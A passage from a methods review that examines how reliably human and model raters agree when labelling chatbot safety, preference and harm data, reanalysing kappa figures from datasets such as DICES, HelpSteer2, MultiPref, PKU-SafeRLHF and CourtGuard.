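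Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES and compared each rater's rules with rules inferred from the experts' labels. Some raters had called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot replied safely. These raters had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these objections to an unclear policy, because the instructions did not specify whether such replies were acceptable.

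They also found differences between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly steered the discussion towards Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Such examples are suggestive at best, because with only 350 conversations and a long list of features, a program can find a rule that separates two groups based on just one or two conversations.

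The method identifies what raters disagree about but not why, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. A rater who objects to a change of subject may have misread the policy or may believe that chatbots have a duty to challenge falsehoods. Further labelling can help to tell these apart:

| Cause | If the rater sees the item again | If the team clarifies the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | The label often changes | Slips continue |
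| Misunderstood task | The label usually stays the same | Raters agree on new items |
| Unclear rule | The label usually stays the same | Raters agree on new items |
| Differing values | The label usually stays the same | Raters may follow the rule but still disagree with it |

Clarifying the instructions can hide differences in raters' values. A team can detect this by asking raters, for each item, both what the policy requires (prescriptive labelling) and what their own opinion is (descriptive labelling). If raters agree only on the policy question, they understand the rule but do not share the values behind it.

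### The same rater at a second sitting

One test is to have raters label the same items twice and compare each rater's self-agreement with the agreement between raters, since inconsistent raters will disagree with each other even if they share a construct. Suppose two raters do this with two equally common labels, and Cohen's kappa between the two sittings is 0.64 for one rater and 0.36 for the other. If their lapses are independent and they have the same concept of harm, their expected kappa with each other is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48. An observed kappa of 0.48 would therefore be no evidence that their concepts differ. If each rater's kappa between sittings were 0.95, the same 0.48 would mean that they held stable views and often disagreed.

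Such checks seem to be rare for harm labels. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports no known use of them in earlier work on labelling hate speech. Ajayi and colleagues, however, repeated some questions in a practice round to see whether their raters were consistent.

A study of a very different kind of text suggests that the problem could be serious. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared an expert's readings of three Sumerian myths at sittings months apart. The expert divided each myth into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the chain of events. The divisions were much the same each time, but the labels changed in every myth because the expert started much the same sequence of roles one step earlier or later. This is one person doing a highly interpretive task, and labels for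 obvious threats are probably more stable. Still, it shows that a rater's standard can shift as a whole. When that happens, the lapses are not independent and the calculation above is only approximate.

Raters who label the same items again after a day may remember their answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A team can reduce the influence of memory by mixing the repeated items with many new ones. If the team waits a year instead, raters may have changed their minds for good reasons.

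### Is some disagreement valid?

Many content analysts treat disagreement as unreliability whatever its cause. If one coder says a post contains a threat and another disagrees, the number of threats counted will depend on who did the coding. On this view, a team should either tighten its instructions until coders agree or drop the category.

Baden and colleagues, who argue that some disagreement between coders is valid, give an example from a project on conspiracy theories. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a commenter on an Israeli news site asked whether it wasn't strange that doctors and nurses had not yet been infected and died. The commenter may have been hinting at a plot or just puzzled. In another project, on election forecasts, a politician wrote that Donald Trump would "likely not win". Coders could correctly record this as either a likely defeat or an unlikely victory. A tie-breaking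 rule would produce agreement here, but it can make equivalent statements look different in the data.

They propose having several coders label each text, or at least having many coders label a sample, to find out which disagreement is replicable. The team would then subtract the replicable disagreement from the total before calculating reliability. Large panels make this possible. In DICES, 59% of raters called the lynching conversation unsafe, and the figure for another 104 people from the same population would probably be within about 13 percentage points of that.

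Under this proposal, a team could not excuse a poor result by calling the disagreement valid unless it showed that the disagreement recurs. But recurrence is not enough to show that disagreement is valid, because a confusing item can cause the same mistake in every panel. Some DICES raters judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Any new pool would probably include raters who made the same error, and they would disagree with the other raters about the same conversations. Clearer instructions could remove that disagreement, but they would not settle whether a chatbot ought to challenge a racist remark.

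## What do agreement figures for preference data show?

When raters choose between two responses, the order is usually arbitrary, so they pick the first about as often as the second and chance agreement is about 50%. Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and AC1 then all equal twice the percent agreement minus one. But published figures range from 63% agreement, which is a kappa of about 0.26, to a weighted kappa of 0.89. Much of the difference comes from whom each research team compared, how it handled ties and which labels it kept.

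### The first figures, 2019 to 2022

Agreement can look poor because of the number of options alone. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers chose among four outputs, so guessing would match another person's choice 25% of the time. Labellers matched the researchers on 38% of items when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. After correction for chance, the 46% becomes 0.28, which is equivalent to 64% agreement when choosing between two outputs.

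Later projects used pairs. The last column below assumes that the figures exclude ties.

| Project | Comparison | Percent agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Labellers with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Labellers with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened labellers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
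| | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI kept labellers who agreed with its researchers often enough during the labellers' training. It told them which summary the researchers had chosen on some practice items, and why. Their 77% agreement with researchers therefore partly measures how well they had learned the researchers' standard. That could explain why labellers agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other, although the margins of error overlap. The calculation also excluded every comparison on which either person was indifferent, which removed many of the comparisons where the summaries were closest in quality.

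Agreement also depended on which summaries were compared. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from a person.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI screened the contractors for agreement with its own researchers, using a soft cutoff of 75%. It also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and members of this group agreed with each other more often than the screened contractors did. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have produced the high agreement, unless the second group had easier comparisons.

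The InstructGPT percentages are less precise than they look, because ranking nine responses produces 36 comparisons that depend on one another. The passage reporting agreement also leaves unclear how OpenAI counted ties, which the labelling interface encouraged for responses of similar quality and which OpenAI dropped when training its reward model.

OpenAI also divided the screened labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices they had learned from. The groups evidently shared most of what a model could learn from their choices. All the labellers had also worked from the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room.

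Anthropic did much less to standardise its raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with its models, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Their 63% agreement with researchers comes from about 320 comparisons, so the margin of error is about five points, and the researchers suspected the sample was poor. The dataset contained no ties and none of the weakest preferences, so comparisons that the crowdworkers found close do not explain the low figure. The 63% probably measures how often researchers and lightly instructed crowdworkers share an intuition, whereas OpenAI's 77% measures agreement between people trained towards a common standard.

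### Better work and selection in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement at three stages of an NVIDIA project. About 1,000 Americans scored responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Each person scored both responses to a prompt, one after the other. Three people rated each sample, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The agreement figures are Cohen's kappas, with each disagreement weighted by the square of the distance between the scores.

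| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial labels | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of the changes between the first and second rows improved the labeling itself. The team clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions, and at least two people reviewed every label. But the team also kept only the three most similar of up to five labels, and removed labels from raters it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. The published figures do not separate the effects of these changes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 would carry over to new raters.

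Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.706 to 0.791 entirely because of selection. The team dropped about 10% of the samples, those whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, and relabelled none. Consistent with this, kappa rose by 0.078 for correctness, which correlates with helpfulness at 0.94, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which are almost unrelated to helpfulness.

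In the earlier stage, by contrast, kappa rose by 0.12 for complexity and 0.19 for verbosity. If the team chose the three most similar labels by their helpfulness scores, clearer guidelines or the removal of careless raters probably explains most of those rises. If it compared labels on all five qualities, choosing similar labels could also have produced the rises.

The team and its supplier, Scale AI, excluded about half of all labels. An average of 3.41 people rated each sample, so keeping only three labels per sample would remove about 12% of the total, and dropping a tenth of the samples would remove about 9% more. More than half of the exclusions must therefore have come from other steps, such as the reviews and the removal of raters. Those steps could have removed careless work, unusual opinions or both.

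A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's filtered labels scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on Anthropic's data. But the two datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labelling format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering. OpenAI tested filtering on its summary data and found that it generally made reward models less accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than others but still worth including, and leaving out the workers who agreed least did not help.

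### Three quantities from one project

HelpSteer2's raters also stated which of two responses they preferred, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) with no zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw choices. Kappa rose to 0.843 when the team kept only the three most similar choices for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still differed by more than two points. It rose to 0.878 when the team also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero.

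The rise in agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 comes entirely from selection, because the guidelines and raters did not change. Suppose five people rate a pair of responses −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The filter keeps only 1, 2 and 2, which turns a three-to-two split into a unanimous preference for the second response. Wang and colleagues take 0.878 as a sign of good reliability, but 0.489 is still the best estimate of how well two new raters would agree on new pairs.

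Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a third figure, 0.389, in *Diverging Preferences*. They inferred each person's preference by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's. They also restored labels that the public release had left out, which gave them about 12,000 pairs instead of 10,681.

| What kappa compares | Labels included | Weighted Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
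| Helpfulness scores for one response | Initial labels | 0.465 |
| Helpfulness scores for one response | After all filtering | 0.791 |
| Stated preference between two responses | Before filtering | 0.489 |
| Stated preference between two responses | After all filtering | 0.878 |
| Preference inferred from two helpfulness scores | Including those left out of the release | 0.389 |

The 0.389 is lower than the 0.791 partly because it includes more disagreement and partly because it measures something different. Raters can agree that both responses to an easy question are good without agreeing on which is better. Suppose the scores for single responses have a reliability of 0.50, and the scores for the two responses to a prompt correlate at 0.20. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a reliability of (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.375. Subtraction removes the agreement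 about how good the two responses are as a pair but keeps the errors in both scores. It also cancels out each rater's general strictness, and this raises reliability.

Developers who train a model to predict scores need to know how reliable the scores are, but for those who train on choices between responses, the relevant figure is 0.489 or 0.389.

### What the 0.890 in HelpSteer3-Preference means

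*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. The team attributes the agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and high-disagreement samples. Recruitment may well have helped, since the people who judged code had worked in software and those who judged science questions had relevant degrees.

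But the team calculated kappa after applying much the same filter as before. It removed every comparison in which any rater considered neither response valid. From the three to five labels on each remaining comparison, it kept the three that agreed most, and it dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points. The widest disagreement this filter allows is a set such as 1, 1 and 3, in which the squared difference between two labels averages 2.7. Final preferences in the dataset had a standard deviation of 1.95. With that much variation, the squared difference between two labels from unrelated comparisons would average about 9.4. Even if every comparison had the widest disagreement allowed, kappa would be about 1 − 2.7 / 9.4 = 0.72. If the calculation treats −1 and 1 as neighbouring scores, the minimum is about 0.56. The reported kappa is above both minimums, but a kappa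 that cannot come near zero should not be judged by the usual thresholds.

The paper compares its agreement figure of 0.890 with the earlier dataset's 0.878, but only the new figure includes comparisons whose average rounded to zero. Including them would lower the earlier figure to 0.843.

Differences in kappa within the dataset can also be mistaken for differences in how closely raters agreed. Kappa was 0.896 for general questions and 0.857 for questions in languages other than English, which a different company's raters judged. Those raters gave milder scores, and Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The published standard deviations imply that labels on the same comparison were about equally far apart in both groups. Kappa was higher for general questions mainly because the scores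 varied more from one comparison to the next.

In September 2026, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser audited the released labels in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They set aside one rater's label at a time and, where all the other raters favoured the same response, checked whether that label did too. In a sample of about 2,500 comparisons, the set-aside label agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong. The researchers warn against reading the 100% as universal agreement, because the calculation leaves out cases in which the other raters disagreed.

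NVIDIA's filter also guaranteed the 100% figure. If one rater had given a 2 and another a −1, their labels would have been three points apart and the team would have dropped the comparison. Raters could therefore disagree about direction in the released data only when all their preferences were slight. The audit's counts imply that the three labels split over direction on about 118 of 2,467 comparisons, or 5%. That figure describes the labels a developer downloads well, but it doesn't show how often a new rater would agree with them.

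None of these figures measures how well people agree about harm, because the team removed tasks with potentially unsafe prompts or responses before collecting preferences.

### Ties and slight preferences

The rule for ties can change percent agreement even when raters' perceptions stay the same. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. On 50 they see the same clear winner, and on the other 50 neither sees any difference.

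| How the project handles the 50 close pairs | Percent agreement |
|---|---|
| It forbids ties, and both raters guess | 75% |
| It allows ties, and both raters use them | 100% |
| Only one rater uses ties, and a tie against a choice counts as disagreement | 50% |
| Only one rater uses ties, and a tie against a choice earns half credit | 75% |
| Only one rater uses ties, and a tie against a choice counts as agreement | 100% |
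| Only one rater uses ties, and the team drops those pairs | 100% |

Preference strength has a similar effect on weighted kappa. Suppose the project forbids ties, and the raters give 3 or −3 to the clear pairs and guess between 1 and −1 on the close ones. They disagree about which response is better on 25 of the 100 pairs, so Cohen's kappa for direction is 0.50. Each disagreement has a squared distance of 4, so the average over all 100 pairs is 1. If the two raters' labels were unrelated, the average would be 10, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1 / 10 = 0.90. A reward model trained only on which response won would still receive random labels on half the pairs.

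Agreement on preference data can depend heavily on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had graduate students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with a "no preference" option that they chose 20% of the time. Two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, or 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer.

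Giving half credit when only one of the two choices being compared is a tie raises the agreement expected by chance. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used this rule to compare a fourth person's choice with the majority choice of three others, and found 62.7% agreement. People who answered at random would score at least 50% if they favoured the first and second responses equally often, and 56% if they also called a third of the pairs ties. The 62.7% is therefore only slightly better than chance.

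Agreement is not always low when labelers can choose a tie. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students label 300 pairs of Chinese responses with ties allowed, and any two students agreed on 77–80% of the pairs. The students all worked in computer science, and the responses came from models ranging from very small to very large, so many of the choices may have been easy.

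NVIDIA forbade ties so that raters would commit to a choice and look harder for small differences. As evidence that this worked, Wang and colleagues report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a consistent preference. But the filter could have created some of that consistency. If three people guessed between the two slightest preferences, they would all agree on a quarter of pairs by chance. If five people guessed, at least three would always agree, and the filter would keep three who did, as it did with the coin-tossers in the earlier example.

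How a study counts slight preferences can change which dataset appears to have more disagreement. By their main definition, Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. This definition leaves out pairs on which every rater gave a tie or only a slight preference. When they counted only pairs with at least one strong preference for each response, the shares were 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The comparison is rough because HelpSteer2's preferences come from score differences.

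### Scoring responses singly or in pairs

Many developers assume that people find it easier to compare two responses than to score one. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having the same 33 students do both, at different times and in a different order. They turned each student's two scores into a preference and compared the results:

| | Scored singly | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
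| Same preference, or either had none | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Agreement between students was almost the same in the two formats, but the labels differed. A student's preference in one format matched their preference in the other only 60% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. Students agreed with themselves across formats about as often as two students agreed within one format. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure related but different things. Some of the mismatch probably came from students changing their minds between sittings, but the experiment can't show how much because nobody repeated the same format.

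They also found that the pairs with the largest disagreements mostly differed between the two formats, and concluded that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the items. That conclusion seems too strong. Only two people labelled each pair, so many of the large disagreements were due to chance, and a second round of labelling in the same format might also have produced different pairs.

Bansal and colleagues found even less consistency between formats. Preferences inferred from people's scores differed from their direct choices on 58% of 500 comparisons. This figure includes cases where one format gave a tie and the other a choice, and ties were more likely because people often gave the top score of 7. The responses in conflicting pairs also tended to be similar in quality. Bansal and colleagues noticed that people sometimes scored the more detailed response higher but chose the more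 accurate one when they saw both.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how attractive people find images, found higher agreement when raters compared images directly than when they scored them. Fleiss's kappa for five raters was 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for preferences inferred from scores. All five made the same choice on 42.4% of pairs, but gave the same score to only 5.7% of images. The gap between these percentages exaggerates the advantage of direct comparison, because raters had three possible answers when choosing and five when scoring. Together with the results from Dsouza and Kovatchev, this suggests that comparing responses in pairs raises agreement slightly at most.

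### Why people prefer different responses

MultiPref is useful for studying disagreement because it kept every rater's answer. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 response pairs, each labeled by two people with graduate degrees in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers. Raters could call a tie, and did so about a quarter of the time in the version *ResponseRank* used. Weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.268, which is not directly comparable with HelpSteer2's 0.389 because MultiPref's raters compared the responses with each other.

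Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on and recorded what might have caused each disagreement. A disagreement could have several causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
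| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the raters. Responses often differ in length even when all raters agree on which is better, so a difference in length may not have caused a given disagreement. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

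Disagreements over refusals matter most for safety. In one MultiPref example, a user asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response rejected the idea and the other listed some methods. In other pairs, both responses declined, but one lectured the user and the other apologised. A rater who dislikes lectures and one who thinks a prejudiced question deserves a correction could choose different responses even if they agree completely about what is dangerous.

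Annotators seem to disagree less when asked about one quality at a time. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Two people may agree that one response is safer and the other more helpful, but weigh those qualities differently. Asking separate questions captures that agreement, but the developer must still decide how much each quality should count.

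### Would the same person choose the same response again?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that some labels do not express preferences. People may answer because a task demands it, or form an opinion on the spot in response to the wording. To test this, the researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100 and sometimes rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once.

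Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had judged two very similar exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (20%). They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs, but the 20% figure is safer to quote. Both figures can be right only if raters with many such pairs were much more consistent than the others, or if the median leaves out raters who were always consistent.

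In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, but the scores differed by an average of 35 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved content nobody would have a real preference about, and that in 14 more the rater had constructed a preference on the spot.

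The researchers selected all 44 cases for their inconsistency, so those 25 cases don't show that 57% of preference labels are meaningless. They also inferred the reasons for the inconsistency from the content. Someone who rates a greeting 10 and later 100 may have no opinion of it, or may be scoring it relative to other responses they have just read. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that nobody yet knows how common the problem is.

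Someone who changes their choice may also have a real but weak preference. If they would choose the first response 75% of the time, they will agree with themselves on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of repeats. Two people with the same weak preference will also agree 62.5% of the time, which is almost exactly how often Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed. Having people judge some pairs twice would separate weak preferences from firm but opposing ones, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used preference datasets contain few such repeats.

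## What do agreement figures for harm labels show?

Published kappas for harm labels range from 0.13 to 1.00. "Harmful" can mean that a response failed to refuse, that it would help someone do damage, or that the damage would be severe, and raters agree much more on some of these questions than on others. Prevalence also varies much more than in preference data.

### Four datasets compared

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 265,000 questions with answers from language models. Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond less safely when a risky request contains more detail. Its raters were three language models rather than people.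 The table compares both datasets with the human-labelled responses in *CourtGuard* and with the dataset by He and colleagues, whose raters chose between allow, warn, review and refuse.

| | Ji and colleagues | *CourtGuard* | Wang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 28 crowdworkers; number per item not reported | Three people | Three language models | Two people per case, from a pool of five |
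| Independent labels | No, raters saw GPT-4's label | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| How the team settled disagreements | It sent batches that failed inspection back for relabelling | Majority vote | A model decided 20% of items; votes or medians decided the rest | A panel reviewed 4,964 of 27,819 cases |
| Published agreement | 82–88% | Average Fleiss's kappa of 0.786 | Cohen's kappa of 0.16–0.82, depending on the question | Cohen's kappa of 0.755 |
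| Balance of labels | About half unsafe | All safe in one set, all unsafe in another | Refusals about 13–20%, judging by the kappas | Chance agreement of about 41% |
| Does the figure predate correction? | Not reported | It predates the vote; earlier discussion not reported | Yes | Yes |

Only the figure from He and colleagues clearly comes from people who worked separately and had not yet had their labels corrected.

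### Labels made with GPT-4's help

Ji and colleagues at Peking University had earlier built the BeaverTails dataset and found that people labelled inconsistently even after extensive training. For the new dataset, they therefore had GPT-4 analyse each answer and propose a label, which raters could consult before giving their own. The team credits this with making the labels more consistent than in BeaverTails, but labels would also become more consistent if raters accepted GPT-4's suggestions without thinking.

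GPT-4 then helped inspect the results by checking 20% of each batch. If fewer than 80% of the checked labels passed, the team sent the whole batch back. A rater who had accepted every suggestion would pass easily if GPT-4 gave the same answers the second time. Human inspectors then checked 10% of the data and required 85% to pass, and researchers made a final check with a similar standard.

Crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 on 82.3% of items, with the human inspectors on 85.1% and with the researchers on 83.8%. The project manager and the researchers agreed most often, on 88.2%. If these percentages refer to the choice between safe and unsafe, they correspond to kappas of about 0.65 to 0.76. The comparison doesn't include how often two crowdworkers agreed with each other, although crowdworkers produced the labels.

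If the percentages come from batches that had already passed inspection, the inspection partly guaranteed them. Suppose each of a rater's labels has a 75% chance of passing GPT-4's check. The rater would reach 80% on a sample of 100 items about one time in seven by luck, and a rejected batch gets another try.

### Refusal, help and severity

Wang and colleagues had three language models judge the same 16,000 responses in several ways. The ranges below cover all three pairs of models.

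| What the models judged | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the response refused | 93–94% | 0.74–0.82 |
| Whether it helped the user towards a risky goal | 73–80% | 0.49–0.61 |
| How safe it was, from 0 to 4 | 36–62% | 0.16–0.50 |

Prevalence does not explain why kappa was higher for refusal than for help. Refusal labels were less balanced, so chance agreement was higher (about 70%, compared with about 50% for help), and higher chance agreement makes a high kappa harder to reach.

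A better explanation is that a refusal is visible in the text, so a rater can point to the sentence in which the model declines. To judge whether a response helped, a rater has to predict what someone could do with it. *CourtGuard* gives an example from another dataset, JailJudge, in which a model explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. JailJudge's label was "safe", but *CourtGuard* considers the answer unsafe because the policy it applies forbids harmful misinformation. A rater can easily see that the answer isn't a refusal, but to recognise it as harmful, they need some medical knowledge and have to know that the policy covers false health advice.

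To rate severity, raters must also predict how serious the consequences would be. Ji and colleagues define harm as minor if people can deal with it themselves, moderate if a government or professional body needs to step in, and severe if it needs national or international resources. Two raters can agree that a response helps someone bribe an official but expect consequences of very different severity. Intent is even harder to judge, because the text may not reveal it. Cisco's raters, for instance, disagreed about intent in 30% of conversations when judging non-violent crime.

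Differences in strictness caused many of the disagreements about help. The percentages and kappas for the three pairs imply that two of the models differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they labeled a response as having helped. In more than nine in ten of their disagreements, the same model gave that label and the other did not. The two models seem to have applied similar criteria for what helps a user but different thresholds for how much help is too much. A clearer rule might fix the difference in thresholds.

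Offering more options also lowers agreement. Wang and colleagues had the same models score, from 0 to 4, how well a tested model had understood a request, and kappa was 0.08 to 0.25. When the researchers reduced the same scores to pass or fail, kappa rose to between 0.25 and 0.48. The safety scale has the further problem that it also measures helpfulness. A 3 means a clear refusal and a 4 means a refusal with a constructive alternative, so raters who differ between 3 and 4 disagree about how helpful the refusal was, not about the danger.

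Whether people follow the same pattern is less certain. In a check on the models' work, two people separately labelled 400 outputs, with extra borderline cases, and a third person settled their disagreements. Kappa between the benchmark's final labels and the human consensus was 0.57 for refusal, 0.53 for help and 0.27 for the safety score. Agreement was again lowest on severity, but refusal's lead over help was much smaller than it was among the models. The instructions count a cautious reply as a refusal only if it sets a firm boundary, so labelling borderline replies requires judgement here too. The paper does not report how well the two people agreed with each other. In SalamahBench, the experts' kappa was lower for refusal than for safety, although their percent agreement was higher for refusal.

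A classifier trained by Ji and colleagues provides indirect evidence about how consistently raters labeled severity. It separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm. Minor and severe harm were about equally rare, so rarity cannot explain the gap between those two scores. Raters may have been least consistent about minor harm. But minor harm also borders on both safe answers and moderate harm, so a classifier can confuse it with either.

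Low agreement on individual scores does not necessarily undermine a comparison of averages. Wang and colleagues found that adding detail to a risky request lowered the safety score by 0.44 points on average, across 2,335 pairs of responses. The drop was 0.50 when they used only votes and medians to settle disagreements, and 0.39 among the items that a model had adjudicated. Random errors largely cancel out over that many pairs, but a bias shared by all three raters would remain. For example, the responses to detailed requests were 22 words longer on average, so a tendency to see longer answers as less safe would have exaggerated the effect.

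### The nine sets behind an average of 0.786

The 0.786 in *CourtGuard* is an average over nine sets of responses. Eight contain responses to different methods of attacking a model, and the ninth, Alpaca, contains answers to ordinary instructions. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, assuming all three people labelled every response.

| Set | Responses | Unanimous | Fleiss's kappa | Share of rarer label | Agreement on rarer label |
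|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 100 | 100% | 1.000 | 0% | None to measure |
| Adaptive Attacks | 50 | 100% | 1.000 | 0% | None to measure |
| PAIR | 100 | 93% | 0.893 | 32% | 93% |
| TAP | 100 | 90% | 0.855 | 36% | 91% |
| DrAttack | 100 | 87% | 0.826 | 47% | 91% |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 83% | 0.773 | 48% | 88% |
| GCG | 100 | 80% | 0.725 | 41% | 84% |
| DAN | 100 | 92% | 0.527 | 6% | 56% |
| Puzzler | 100 | 64% | 0.475 | 35% | 66% |

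The perfect kappas for Alpaca and Adaptive Attacks should not have been reported, because kappa is undefined when raters gave every response the same label. The automatic classifiers' scores show that the raters called every Alpaca response safe and every Adaptive Attacks response unsafe.

Such uniform sets provide some evidence, since the raters labelled none of the 100 ordinary answers harmful and recognised 50 successful attacks. But someone who clicked "safe" for the whole Alpaca set without reading it would have done equally well there. The samples are also small. Raters who never disagree on 50 responses could still disagree on up to about 6% of similar ones, or about 3% for a sample of 100.

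Without the two undefined values, the average falls to 0.725, but kappa for all 850 responses pooled together is about 0.82. Both figures are valid. The 0.725 measures how well the raters agreed within a typical set of attacks, while the 0.82 also reflects how well they agreed in telling ordinary answers from successful attacks, which is easy. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how raters handle one new kind of attack, and the results for individual sets are better still.

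DAN and Puzzler have similar kappas for different reasons. In the DAN set, the raters split on only eight responses, but just 18 of the 300 labels were the rarer label, and at most three responses received it from every rater. Changing a single label could move kappa to between 0.44 and 0.61. This is too little evidence to tell whether the raters could recognise the rarer kind of response.

In the Puzzler set, the three raters split on 36 of the 100 responses, and both labels were common. This disagreement is much better established. Puzzler attacks hint at a harmful request without stating it, so raters may have had to infer what an answer was about. The majority called 74 responses unsafe, and the paper scored classifiers against the majority labels. A classifier could therefore lose a point on any of the 36 split responses by giving the same label as the dissenting rater.

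Wang and colleagues also report a perfect kappa that may depend on a single output. Their three models agreed completely about which of 32,000 outputs wrongly refused a harmless request. The final labels contain one such refusal among 2,000 responses to harmless requests. If it was the only one in the 32,000, a model that missed it would have had a kappa of 0 with each of the other two, while percent agreement would have stayed above 99.99%.

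### Agreement in each language

An agreement figure for a multilingual dataset may be a poor guide to agreement in any one of its languages. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined 21 resources that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. They treated each language within a resource as a separate slice. Only six of the 25 slices had an agreement statistic calculated from that language's own labels.

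| Language | Slices | Slices with their own figure | Published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 7 | 2 | 0.75 and 0.66 |
| Swahili | 10 | 3 | 0.55, 0.13, and a rise from 0.44 to 0.55 |
| French | 8 | 1 | About 0.47 |

The review excluded figures for a whole multilingual collection and comparisons between a person and a model. It also excluded a check in which one validator reviewed 20 examples, because one person's judgements cannot show agreement between people.

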